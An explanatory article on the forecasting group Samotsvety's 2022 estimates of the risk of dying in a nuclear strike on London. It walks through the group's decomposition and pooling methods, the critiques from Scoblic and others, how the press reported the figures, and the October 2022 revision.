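# Samotsvety's 2022 forecast of the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London

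## What did the forecasters estimate in March 2022, and how?

In March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated that someone living in London had a 24-in-a-million chance of dying in a nuclear strike within the next month. This is 24 micromorts, or about 1 chance in 42,000. The group did not recommend leaving the city. It posted the estimate on 10 March on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good.

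The worry was common that month. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and three days later President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert. *Ukraine conflict* (Mellor, 2022) reported that by 6 March Putin had likened Western sanctions to a declaration of war and a Cambridge academic had urged Britain to prepare for a nuclear attack. Metaculus (2022), an online prediction platform, recruited its own team of forecasters to look at nuclear risk for the rest of the year.

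Samotsvety had formed around three forecasters, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. Its reputation rested largely on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament that a Georgetown University research centre had set up. The team won the first two seasons by wide margins. Relative scores compare a forecaster's errors with those of the rest of the field, and lower is better. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists a relative score of −0.912 for 2020, against −0.062 for the second-best team, and −3.259 for 2021, against −0.889.

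Eight people gave forecasts between 6 and 10 March. Five belonged to Samotsvety: Yagudin, Sempere, Lifland, Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro. The three guests were Gregory Lewis, Daniel Filan and a forecaster who goes by @belikewater. Cambeiro and Lewis were superforecasters, the label for people with a top record in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments or their commercial successor. The forecasters chose London because it seemed at high risk and because many effective altruists live there. They would have put the risk at 12 to 16 micromorts for San Francisco and most other major cities.

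### The question and its four steps

The answer to the group's question would be zero if no nuclear weapon hit London by 10 April. Otherwise, it would be the share of Londoners killed, "subjectively down-weighted by the percentage of reasonable people that evacuated" when they saw warning signs. Because of this discount, the estimate of 24 micromorts applies to a person who follows the news and leaves if things turn bad, and the average Londoner's risk is higher. Samotsvety (2022) took most of this set-up from Jacob Hilton, who had written an earlier analysis of the same problem.

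The forecasters split the question into a chain of steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps, a method known as decomposition. Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning it assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Pooled forecast | Running product, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear exchange within the month that kills at least one person | 0.067% | 670 |
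| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 121 |
| An informed person has failed to leave beforehand | 25% | 30 |
| A person still in the city dies | 78% | 24 |

The first two steps together give a chance of about 0.012% for a strike on London that month, which Samotsvety rounded to 0.01% in its October 2022 update. Some forecasters started one step earlier, with the chance of any direct fighting between Russia and NATO, and some split the second step into several because they disagreed about how likely a small strike on London was.

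J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear security specialist whose own estimate was more than ten times higher, at first read the 78% in the third step as the effect of one tactical nuclear weapon, a weapon for battlefield use. The forecasters told him that they had a wider mix of attacks in mind, including one or more strategic weapons, the larger kind that a state aims at cities, leadership or nuclear forces. For the fourth step, escape, Yagudin and Sempere had in mind readers who would leave on early signals, possibly before anybody had fired a nuclear weapon.

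Anyone who doubts they would do this can leave out the third step. The risk is then 0.067% × 18% × 78%, or about 94 micromorts, four times the headline figure.

The group also converted the risk into expected hours of life lost. Someone with 50 years left to live and a 24-in-a-million chance of losing them loses, on average, 0.0012 years, or roughly 10 hours. The version in Sempere's newsletter, *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), put this at about 6% of a month's productive time, assuming a 40-hour working week. This was the main argument for staying in London, since someone who moved out for a month would probably lose more than 10 hours to finding somewhere to live and working from there. For someone who would never leave early, the expected loss is about 41 hours, or a quarter of a working month, which makes the decision much closer. The advice was therefore to stay until the warning signs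 appeared.

Filan noted in *What's the chance a smart London resident dies of a Russian nuke in the next month?* (2022) that the average English person faces about 24 micromorts of risk a day just by being alive. Older people bear most of that risk. A 20-year-old faces about one micromort a day, so for a young Londoner the March forecast added roughly three and a half weeks' worth of ordinary risk to a single month.

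### How eight answers became one

The forecasters pooled their answers with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so for a forecaster with probability *p* the odds are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). With *n* forecasters:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

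Suppose one person thinks an event has a 1% chance and another thinks 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, and the lower forecast barely affects it. The geometric mean of odds is 0.1%, which is a tenth of the higher forecast and ten times the lower one. This is usually a more sensible average for rare events, where people disagree by factors of ten or a hundred.

One weakness of the geometric mean is that a single estimate very close to zero can lower it sharply. The forecasters' individual totals ranged from 0.0001 micromorts, a chance of one in ten billion, to 112.5. If eight forecasters all estimated 24 micromorts and one of them switched to 0.0001, the geometric mean would fall to about 5, while a switch to 112.5 would raise it only to 29.

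The group used a trimmed aggregate, which drops the highest and lowest answers before pooling. This gave the headline estimate of 24 micromorts, with a range of 7 to 61. With every answer included, the result was 3.1 micromorts, about an eighth as much. The group said it trimmed the answers because the outliers were so extreme. The 3.1 does look like the worse summary, since it depends so heavily on a forecast of one in ten billion, and it is hard to see what anyone could know about Russian intentions that would justify such confidence. But trimming was a judgement call, and it changed the headline estimate more than most of the arguments about Russia did.

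Part of the effect came from the first step, the monthly chance of nuclear war. When a commenter on the Forum asked why this was as low as 0.034%, half the trimmed figure, the group replied that one forecaster had given a very low estimate.

Filan had written up his own estimate, which was at the high end, at about 100 micromorts. He put the chance of a nuclear exchange that month at 0.18%, with a one in four chance that it would reach London, a one in two chance that a resident would not get out, and a one in two chance that a person still there would die. Multiplied together, these give 112.5 micromorts, the top of the untrimmed range. Lifland's total was 51. Sempere gave the lowest chance that an exchange would reach London, about 5%, partly because he thought defenders might intercept the missiles. A commenter objected that London has no missile defence and that modern warheads almost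 never fail. Sempere said he might go up to 8 or 10%, but the pooled figure did not change because trimming had already removed his answer. He guessed that if the other forecasters also raised their answers by a fifth, the total would rise from 24 to about 30 micromorts.

### Where the low numbers came from

The final estimate is low mainly because the forecasters gave the first step a low probability. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event of this kind happens, and then adjust for current news. Samotsvety started from Luisa Rodríguez's published estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, from Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). Samotsvety thought this was too high for the years since the Cold War, because governments had better ways to defuse a crisis and had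 learnt from their close calls.

Rodríguez had drawn on three very different estimates. A study of near misses put the yearly chance of an accidental US–Russia nuclear war at 0.9%. A survey of 50 national security experts gave 0.24% for war of any origin. She worked out the third, 0.01%, from superforecasters' answers in 2018: a 1% chance that some state would kill someone with a nuclear weapon before 2021, times a 3% chance that the deaths would include one in Russia. The group trusted this last estimate most. The plain average of the three is 0.38%. Their geometric mean is 0.13%, the baseline that Yagudin and Sempere later defended in their reply to Scoblic. Much of the disagreement about the baseline is therefore about how to average three estimates when the largest is ninety times the smallest.

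For the first step, Lifland put the baseline at about 0.1% a year and multiplied it by ten for the war in Ukraine, which gave 1% a year, or roughly 0.08% a month. If he had kept the tenfold increase but started from Rodríguez's 0.38%, the same chain of steps would have given about 110 micromorts.

Sempere attached a model that gives nearly the same estimate by a different method. It uses Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of events that have never happened. After *n* trials without the event, the chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year from 1953, when his model has Russia acquiring nuclear weapons, to 2022 gives *n* = 69 and a chance of 1/71, or 1.4% a year. That is 0.12% a month. Sempere then halved it, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate, and got 0.06%. The agreement is odd because Lifland thought an average year very safe and 2022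 ten times worse, while Sempere's model makes no adjustment for the war.

For the second step, the forecasters argued that the first use of a nuclear weapon would not lead directly to a strike on London. In the scenario they considered more likely, Putin warns that he would see an intervention by NATO troops as a threat to Russia's existence and might respond with a nuclear weapon. NATO takes this for a bluff and intervenes, and Russia fires a small tactical nuclear weapon at a military target while staying in contact with Washington. Both sides would have some chance to stop at each stage. Striking London would also be dangerous for Russia, because Britain has nuclear weapons and would probably retaliate with them.

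Hilton's estimate was about ten times higher. By Samotsvety's comparison, he thought a nuclear exchange was about four times as likely as they did, and a death in London, given an exchange, about twice as likely. The comparison is rough because Hilton had forecast the whole crisis and assigned 10% of the risk to the coming week, and the group guessed that he would assign about 25% to the month. One reader of *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* recalled Hilton's figure for nuclear war as 1%. A quarter of that is 0.25%, which is close to four times Samotsvety's 0.067%. People commenting on Hilton's analysis had pointed out that a state trying to destroy an enemy's leadership in one strike would have good reason to aim at the capital.

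The group also paid an outside forecaster, Clay Graubard, who had followed the war more closely, to check its estimate. He put the chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine at 3%, with a range of 1 to 8%, and the chance that it would then spread to NATO at 55%, with a range of 10 to 90%. Samotsvety converted this into 1.3% a year and found it in line with its own 0.8%. The two central figures multiply to 1.65%, so the conversion must involve some further step. The agreement is arguably weak evidence, because multiplying the ranges gives anything from 0.1% to 7.2%, which would include almost any forecast in this debate. Graubard also suggested that Putin might give a warning before bombing a large city, which would help people trying to get out.

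### The objection that March 2022 was no average month

One commenter on the Forum thought the estimate in the first step was far too low because it looked like the risk in an ordinary month, and this was not an ordinary month. The commenter compared it to using the record of all flights to judge the chance of a cancellation during a winter storm. They thought the right comparison was with the Cuban missile crisis, the fall of the Soviet Union and perhaps half a dozen similar episodes, and on that basis guessed that the forecast was too low by a factor of ten to a hundred.

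The forecasters agreed that the month was unusually dangerous, but they compared it with milder cases, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Russia's wars in Georgia and Crimea. They also thought both sides had by then worked out that NATO could send arms but could not impose a no-fly zone. Lifland suspected that the main disagreement was about how risky an average month is, and the commenter's own estimate supports this. The commenter found it hard to believe that the chance of nuclear war over the past 70 years had been below 50%. Spread evenly, 50% over 70 years is about 1% a year, ten times Lifland's baseline. Someone who starts from 1% would not see 0.8% a year during a war as an increase.

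Yagudin's answer left the baseline alone and asked how much any crisis can raise it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be rearranged like this:

P(war given crisis) / P(war) = P(crisis given war) / P(crisis)

The left side is the factor by which the crisis multiplies the risk of war. The numerator on the right is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed 1 / P(crisis), where P(crisis) is the chance one would have given such a crisis beforehand. If that was 10%, the crisis raises the risk at most tenfold, and it reaches tenfold only if every nuclear war would have begun with a crisis of this kind. To get a hundredfold increase, one would have to have given the events in Ukraine less than a 1% chance. Yagudin thought that was much too low, given Russia's record there, and said a reasonable forecaster should have put the chance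 of a serious worsening above 10%. The commenter dropped the hundredfold figure but kept the tenfold one.

Filan guessed that a year with a nuclear exchange would have a 3 in 10 chance of featuring something like the Ukraine conflict. For a year without one, he put the chance at about 1 in 10, rounding up from 6 crisis years out of 70 (Cuba, Afghanistan, Yugoslavia and the first invasion of Ukraine). The war therefore tripled his odds of a nuclear exchange. In a deliberately pessimistic version, he raised the 3 in 10 to certainty, which is Yagudin's ceiling, and used worse figures for the other steps. This gave a 0.4% chance of death within the month, and Filan wrote that one should definitely leave at that level of risk.

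The argument is sound, but the limit on how much the risk could have increased depends on how the event is defined and on the unit of time. "Russia attacks Ukraine again" had a higher prior chance than "Russia launches a full invasion and puts its nuclear forces on alert", so the narrower description allows a larger increase. If such a crisis has a 10% chance of starting in any given year and its dangerous phase lasts three months, only one month in forty is dangerous, and the risk in that month could be forty times the average. Lifland's method spread the year's 1% evenly over twelve months. If most of the danger fell in the first three, the monthly figure for that period would be about four times as high, and the group said it expected the crisis to become less acute with time.

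Lifland at first gave about a 25% chance that the pooled estimate was at least ten times too low, compared with what a hundred excellent forecasters would conclude after a thousand hours' work each. That included a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. A commenter pointed out that, for anyone deciding whether to leave, these chances make the expected risk 7.75 times the published risk *X* (0.75*X* + 0.20 × 10*X* + 0.05 × 100*X*). Most of that comes from the 5% chance. Lifland accepted the point about averages and, largely because of Yagudin's bound, cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%. He still thought his estimate should roughly double.

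## How did Astral Codex Ten, a nuclear expert and others respond?

Four days after the forecast came out, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed it in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), a post on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten. A friend had invited him to a refuge in an empty part of Northern California, arguing that it was better to leave early than to sit in traffic once an attack looked close. Alexander had declined and was wondering whether that was wise, and he took the forecast as reassurance that it was.

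He trusted the number because of the team's record. He argued that tournaments exist to show whose predictions to trust, and Samotsvety had won its tournament by an enormous margin. He called the forecast "a new landmark in translating forecasting results to the real world" because it applied tournaments and pooling to a question that many people were asking. One commenter on the Forum recommended a retroactive grant for the group, partly because several very busy people would otherwise have spent at least an hour each on the same problem.

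The tournament record supports the forecast less than Alexander suggested. WIRED's *Worried About Nuclear War?* (2022) reports that the questions included how many American visas of a certain type would go to Chinese nationals and how much revenue the largest technology firms would earn. A team can excel at these without any practice in telling a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk. The forecasters did have one success closer to the subject, when they bet about $14,000 in late February that Russia would invade Ukraine within the year and won just over $32,000.

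Alexander also said that people usually end up comparing a pooled forecast with one expert they heard on the news, and that in such a case he would side with the forecasters. A very similar case arose on 26 March, when J. Peter Scoblic published *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (2022), which put the risk at 370 micromorts for the month. Scoblic was a senior fellow at the think tank New America and had worked in the US Senate on the approval of New START, the treaty that limits American and Russian strategic warheads. His editor, Josh Rosenberg, worked with Tetlock's research team and presented the review as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ.

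*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) compared the two estimates. Alexander traced most of the difference to two steps, whether a nuclear exchange would reach London and whether an informed person would get out first. He considered the second a "fake disagreement" because the answer depends on the person. Someone who has already left is certain to escape, while someone housebound who never sees the news has no chance. To allow for this, he halved Scoblic's total to 185 micromorts and concluded that the two sides had bounded the risk between 24 and 185 micromorts, at least until a third group produced a different estimate. The remaining dispute was over whether a small nuclear war would grow into a large one.

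Alexander correctly identified the disagreement, but his range tells readers little because 24 micromorts was not a lower bound. Samotsvety's own forecasters ranged from 7 to 61, even after trimming. He also gave the March figure as 24 micromorts per week, when the forecast was for a month. At 24 per week, the monthly risk would be about 100 micromorts, and Scoblic's estimate would be less than four times Samotsvety's. A later Astral Codex Ten post, quoted on the wiki page *Samotsvety Forecasting*, uses the right unit, giving a 0.01% chance per month of a strike on London.

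### Why Scoblic's estimate was higher

Samotsvety's forecast started with the probability of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. Scoblic thought this was a poor place to start, because nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state. He considered the problem close to Knightian uncertainty, in which past experience gives no statistics to estimate from. The probability of conventional war is a little easier to estimate, because Russia and NATO have come close to direct combat over several decades and mostly avoided it. In Syria in 2018, for instance, American troops fought Russian mercenaries without the clash escalating. Scoblic was 95% sure that conventional fighting would come before any nuclear exchange, so he started with the probability of conventional war.

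He put the chance of a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops within a year at 5%. This is simply the midpoint between 0 and 10%, a range he thought defensible because President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American forces to fight in Ukraine. For the chance that such a war would turn nuclear, he asked nuclear experts informally, got a wide spread of answers, mixed in his own judgement and settled on 25%. Multiplied together, these give 1.25% a year, or about 0.104% a month if the risk stays constant. The whole chain is then:

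0.104% × 65% (London hit) × 70% (unable to leave) × 78% (killed) = 0.037%, or 370 micromorts

Scoblic's total is about fifteen times Samotsvety's. His estimate was 1.6 times as high for the chance of a nuclear exchange, 3.6 times as high for the chance that it reaches London and 2.8 times as high for the chance of failing to leave. He and Samotsvety agreed on the share of people killed, although for a single tactical weapon he would have estimated that about 8% of people in central London would die at once.

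Much of Scoblic's criticism concerned the first step, where the numbers differed least. Samotsvety had mentioned new ways to defuse a crisis, but the article it linked to was about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up in 1963. Scoblic found the later measures it might have meant weak. The two countries promised in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other, but they can re-aim them in seconds. The United States moved to a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, which makes them less tempting targets, but Russia did not do the same.

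Samotsvety had also said that governments had learnt from their close calls. Scoblic replied that the lessons matter only if Biden and Putin, the two men who can order a launch, have learnt them. Most of the treaties that let each side see what the other was doing had also collapsed, including those on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights. For an ordinary year without the war, he would therefore have raised Rodríguez's 0.38% to 0.65%, whereas Samotsvety had lowered it.

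Scoblic objected most strongly to the 18% for London. He read it as a confident claim that leaders who had already fired nuclear weapons at each other would manage to stop. Strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War, with almost no evidence. Some think governments would pause at each stage of escalation, but Scoblic leaned towards those who expect escalation to run out of control. Each side has a reason to fire first, because it fears losing its weapons on the ground, and leaders would be deciding in anger and within minutes. He cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise ends in global nuclear war every time.

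Scoblic also thought the forecasters had misunderstood how states choose targets. They considered it unlikely that Russia would aim at huge numbers of civilians, but Russia has other reasons to target a capital. Its doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", and London has many. Scoblic put the chance that Britain would respond to a strike on London by hitting Moscow above 70%, and expected more warheads to hit London after that. In the early 1970s Britain's Ministry of Defence expected two to four five-megaton weapons to land on the city in a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

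These are good reasons to go above 18%, but it is less clear that they justify 65%. Scoblic himself suggested that if Russia were still trying to limit the war, it might begin with military sites, such as the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston or the submarine base at Faslane. The war would then have spread to Britain without a strike on London, so the chance of a strike on London must be lower than the chance that escalation gets out of control. Hyten's remark may also be better evidence about exercises than about wars, since a command that exists to fight a nuclear war has good reason to practise one to the end.

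### The forecasters' reply

Yagudin and Sempere replied in the comments under Scoblic's review that two adjustments would close the gap. The first was about leaving London. Scoblic had imagined people trying to get out on jammed roads after nuclear war had begun on the Continent. The forecasters pointed instead to a list of triggers for leaving drawn up by Robert Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement. Scoblic accepted that anyone who followed such a list would have much better odds, but he still wondered how many people would follow it and whether they would stay away for months if necessary.

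Scoblic's own plans somewhat support the forecasters. When a reader asked whether he was avoiding big cities, he answered that he lived a few blocks from the White House and would happily attend a conference in London, because he expected conventional war to come first. For someone who leaves at the first shots between Russia and NATO, his 70% is too high. Replacing it with Samotsvety's 25% lowers his total to about 132 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere said that this put him within their group's range, though it is above the group's highest individual forecast, 112.5.

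The second adjustment was to the baseline. Rodríguez's figure was 0.38% a year, but the geometric mean of her three sources was 0.13%. Yagudin and Sempere argued that someone who starts from the lower figure should also reach a lower final estimate, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate a bit, and admitted that he had not studied the details of her analysis.

He conceded more than he needed to. He calculated his 370 micromorts from the 5% and the 25%, without using a baseline, so correcting the baseline doesn't change the result. His 1.25% was also not far from Samotsvety's figure for this step. Dividing it by three would give about 0.4% a year, half of Samotsvety's figure, and the totals would then look close only because his lower estimate for the exchange partly offset his higher estimate for London.

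The 0.13% is also fragile, because it depends heavily on the lowest of Rodríguez's three sources, the superforecasters' 0.01%. The geometric mean of the other two is 0.46%. Trimming the sources as Samotsvety trimmed its own forecast would leave only the expert survey's 0.24%.

On the chance of escalation to London, Scoblic had written that with so little data, 50% would be a reasonable starting point. Yagudin and Sempere answered that being unsure does not always mean 50%. They listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to places like London. They argued that someone with no idea which to expect should give each 25%. They then put the chance of escalation to London below 25%, because both governments would know that a strike on London probably meant a strike on Moscow.

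Scoblic agreed that the answer to a hard question need not be 50-50, but said that Samotsvety's answer depended on how they had divided up the possible outcomes. If "contained in Ukraine" is split into three outcomes (one battlefield, one region, the whole country), London's share of the probability shrinks even though nobody has any new information. This objection is correct, but it applies equally to his own 50%, which comes from listing two outcomes.

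The list of four outcomes also doesn't fit the question well. Samotsvety told another commenter that a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine would not in itself count as an exchange with NATO, so much of the second outcome falls outside the question. Dropping it leaves three outcomes with 33% each. Since equal shares can give 25%, 33% or 50% depending on which outcomes are listed, the estimate has to rest on whether fear of retaliation would restrain leaders more than fear of losing their weapons would push them to escalate. Scoblic did not change his mind on this point. The forecasters said his view had raised their estimate slightly.

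They also disputed that nuclear war was beyond statistics, and pointed to Laplace's law. Scoblic asked whether anybody had tested such methods on rare events. In a later exchange, one reader found estimates like 0.1% absurd, given how often warning systems have raised false alarms. A reply applied Laplace's law twice to a list of 16 close calls since 1953. It put the chance of a close call in a given year at 17/71, or 24%, and the chance that one ends in a detonation at 5.8%, or roughly 1/17. The product, 1.4% a year, isn't fresh evidence, because the 17s cancel and leave 1/71. Sempere's model starts from that same figure without considering close calls, and then halves it.

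### A third estimate

In May the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through the same chain in *Ukraine Post #8* (2022) and estimated the risk for the next month at about 100 micromorts. He started from the change in the military balance since the Cold War, when NATO expected to lose a conventional war in Europe and might have needed nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. By 2022 NATO was much stronger than Russia, so it had no reason to use them first and little reason to answer a Russian tactical strike in kind.

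Mowshowitz therefore saw Putin himself as the main danger. Given a first Russian strike, he put the chance that Putin would be willing to escalate to strategic war at 25%, and the chance that his subordinates would carry out the order at 50%. He added a 20% chance that NATO would respond rashly, in which case he used Scoblic's estimate of 65%. Together, these estimates gave a 23% chance that the war would become strategic.

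| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year | no pooled figure | 5% | 5% |
| Nuclear use, given that war | no pooled figure | 25% | 17% |
| Nuclear exchange within a year (for Mowshowitz, first Russian use) | 0.8% | 1.25% | 0.85% |
| London hit (for Mowshowitz, escalation to strategic strikes) | 18% | 65% | 23% |
| Unable to leave | 25% | 70% | 50% |
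| Killed if still there | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| Risk for one month, in micromorts | 24 | 370 | 100 |

Mowshowitz thought a 25% chance of failing to escape in time was fair for someone who leaves when conventional war starts, and 70% for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. He used a figure roughly midway between the two. He also lowered the estimate of the share of people killed, because a person with a plan could reach a subway tunnel.

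The last row overstates the gap between his estimate and Samotsvety's. He estimated 500 micromorts for the year and assigned a fifth of that to the coming month because he expected any escalation to come early. If the monthly risk stayed constant, Samotsvety's estimate would come to about 280 micromorts over a year and Scoblic's to about 4,400. He had both earlier estimates when he made his own, and was a little suspicious that his fell between them.

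### The objection to micromorts

Scoblic also objected to expressing the danger in micromorts or, worse, in lost hours of productivity. He wrote that this "trivializes the apocalypse" and makes it sound like losing time to a short daily nap (ten hours over a month is 20 minutes a day). He compared it to measuring the attacks of 11 September 2001 by the lost working years of the 3,000 people who died, which would leave out the effects on American society and politics. He was 95% sure that policymakers would ignore a forecast in such unemotional terms. If they did take it seriously, they might decide that a 0.067% risk needed no attention. He therefore argued that people should try to imagine nuclear war as well as calculate its probability. Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who had worked on nuclear weapons policy for thirty years, agreed with him in the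 comments.

Another reader defended lost hours as a useful unit for private decisions. This reader had used the forecast to advise friends and family, who could compare the hours they might lose with a month's rent elsewhere and the trouble of moving. The reader would never have written in those terms for a policy audience.

The defence seems right for the question that Samotsvety asked. A micromort counts only the reader's own death, which is most of what matters in deciding where to sleep next month but very little of what matters in deciding how hard a government should work to prevent a war. The disagreement did matter for the personal decision. By Samotsvety's conversion, 370 micromorts mean a loss of about 160 hours of expected life, or a full working month, which would have made leaving London worth serious thought. Scoblic could stay in Washington with such an estimate only because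 he, too, expected a warning.

### How the press reported the number

The worst misquotation was in a June CNN opinion piece that Scoblic co-wrote. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that a group of highly regarded forecasters had put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023 at 0.8%. As Samotsvety pointed out in a footnote to its *Media mentions*, 0.8% was its yearly figure for any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person. It gave an 18% chance that such an exchange would include a strike on London, which makes the yearly chance of a strike on London about 0.14%. The CNN figure was more than five times too high. Scoblic's own review in March had reported the 0.8% correctly.

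The mistake mattered because the article used the figure to check its own new estimate, a 2.4% chance of a strike on NATO cities. That estimate multiplied a 5% chance of conventional war by a deliberately pessimistic 95% chance that it would turn nuclear and a 50% chance that it would then spread to cities. In March, Scoblic had used 25% for the chance of nuclear use, which would have lowered the estimate to 0.6%. London is only one NATO city, so the two forecasts were not directly comparable, but 0.8% made them look much closer than 0.14% would have.

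WIRED correctly reported both main numbers: a 0.01% chance of a strike on London between mid-March and mid-April, which matches Samotsvety's own later summary, and a risk of 24 micromorts per person, which it compared to riding a motorcycle for 144 miles. But it described the 24 micromorts as the risk of staying in London, without mentioning that the estimate was for someone ready to flee. For someone who stayed whatever happened, the risk was about 94 micromorts, equivalent to riding more than 560 miles. El País, in a passage that Samotsvety quotes, included the condition by giving 24 micromorts as the risk to an "alert" citizen.

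## What changed in October 2022?

By late September 2022, Ukraine had retaken large parts of the Kharkiv region. On 21 September Putin announced a mobilisation and said that his nuclear threat was "not a bluff". Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that Ukrainian troops were fighting to recover. Russian doctrine reserves nuclear weapons for threats to Russia itself, so declaring this land Russian tied the doctrine to a battlefield where Putin was losing, according to The National Security Desk's commentary post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026).

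In new estimates published on 3 October, Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear strike on London over the next one to three months at 0.02%, compared with its March estimate of 0.012% for a single month. Both figures are for a weapon hitting the city, and a given Londoner's chance of dying is lower.

### A chain that starts in Ukraine

The October chain of events starts with Russian nuclear use inside Ukraine, which the March forecast did not count. The March chain started one stage later, with a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. In October, Samotsvety asked seven forecasters how likely each step was within a month and within a year.

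| Step | Allowing a month per step | Allowing a year per step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The time limits are added together, so the 0.02% covers strikes up to three months away and the 0.36% covers strikes up to three years away. The forecasters assigned about a third of the year's risk of nuclear use in Ukraine to the first month.

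Before rounding, the monthly chain gives 0.019%, about 1.6 times the March figure, though some of the increase may come from the longer window. The chain leaves out wars that reach London without earlier nuclear use in Ukraine. The forecasters estimated a 0.006% chance of a strike on London that way in October, which brings the total to about 0.025%, roughly double the March figure. The group's direct pooled estimate of a strike on London in October was 0.066%, but Sempere trusted the chain more.

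The panel had also changed, with only four of the eight March forecasters returning (Yagudin, Sempere, Mann and @belikewater) and three new ones joining. Some of the difference between the two numbers may come from this change. The estimated chance that an exchange with NATO would reach London fell from 18% in March to a comparable monthly figure of 14%.

### Pooling the seven answers

For nuclear use in Ukraine within a month, the seven answers were 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%. The group used the same rule as in March. It dropped the 27% and the 0.1%, turned the other five into odds and took their geometric mean:

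(0.0989 × 0.0870 × 0.0753 × 0.0417 × 0.0204)^(1/5) = 0.0560

0.0560 / 1.0560 = 5.3%

Dropping the extremes changed the result much less here than in March. Including all seven answers gives 4.0%. Dropping them had more effect on the second step, where one forecaster put the chance of the conflict spreading at 1 in 100,000. Including every answer there would halve the pooled figure to about 1.3%.

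The group got this calculation wrong at first. The original post gave 8.6% for use within a month, but a commenter on the Forum version (Samotsvety, 2022) worked out that the listed answers should give 5.3%. Sempere agreed and corrected the post on 4 October. The figure for use within a year fell from 23% to 16%, and the London figure fell from 0.055% to 0.02%. The original London figure had implied that the danger had risen almost fivefold since March. Sempere said the correction had shown him how sensitive the results were to individual answers, and the group began looking for more forecasters.

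### Would Putin do it?

The arguments against nuclear use were mostly about how little Russia would gain. One forecaster noted that troops were spread out along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, so a single battlefield weapon would not achieve much. Using one would also alienate countries that had stayed roughly neutral, especially India, and frighten a Russian elite that could still live well at home despite sanctions. Russia had already benefited from ambiguous threats, which had, for instance, made Germany hesitate to send weapons. Ukraine had also crossed supposed red lines by raiding Russia's Belgorod region and striking Crimea, without a nuclear response.

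Several forecasters expected any escalation to be gradual, because each small step gives Russia a chance to extract concessions. Russia might begin with a test, a blast over the Black Sea or a strike on a small island. If it went further, they gave a 96% chance that the weapon would be tactical.

The arguments for higher estimates were mostly about Putin. His gambles had gone badly, and he might lose power if the war dragged on without gains. He might wrongly believe that a nuclear strike would make NATO back away from the territory Russia held. One forecaster still had no convincing explanation of why Putin wanted Ukraine so badly, and took this as a sign that their model of the Kremlin's decisions was too poor to be much use. The same forecaster recalled that superforecasters had misjudged the February invasion by relying too heavily on base rates and underestimating Putin's appetite for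 risk.

Another cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, that forecasts should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person. Outsiders cannot see all of that person's constraints and incentives, and Putin might be badly informed himself. The rule sensibly guards against overconfidence, but it doesn't specify a time period. A 5% chance every month adds up to 46% over a year, nearly three times the group's yearly figure. If the 5% minimum applied to a year instead, the monthly figure could be well under 1%.

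The forecasters disagreed more widely about what would happen next. Some thought spreading the war to NATO would be suicidal for Russia, and that NATO would be unlikely to answer a demonstration blast with nuclear weapons. Others worried about miscalculation, because earlier diplomacy would have failed and nobody has experience of such a crisis. One of them felt able to model the present situation but was uneasy about the later steps, which assume that somebody has already broken the taboo on nuclear use.

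### The advice: leave if Russia uses a tactical weapon

The group estimated that a reader who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours of expected life. It called this estimate the end of "a garden of forking paths" because each choice of method could have changed it. WIRED reported a single figure from Sempere of around 40 micromorts. Keeping March's assumptions about escape and survival gives nearly the same answer (192 in a million × 25% × 78% = 37 micromorts), or about 16 hours of expected life lost.

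The group guessed that moving away would still mean losing more than that for most readers. It recommended leaving major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, because the risk would then rise about tenfold. The corrected numbers support a larger increase. Once the first step has happened, only the 2.5% and 14% probabilities are left to multiply, so London's chance of a strike over the following two months becomes 0.36%, about 19 times what it was before. The tenfold estimate fits the uncorrected 8.6% better and may have been based on it.

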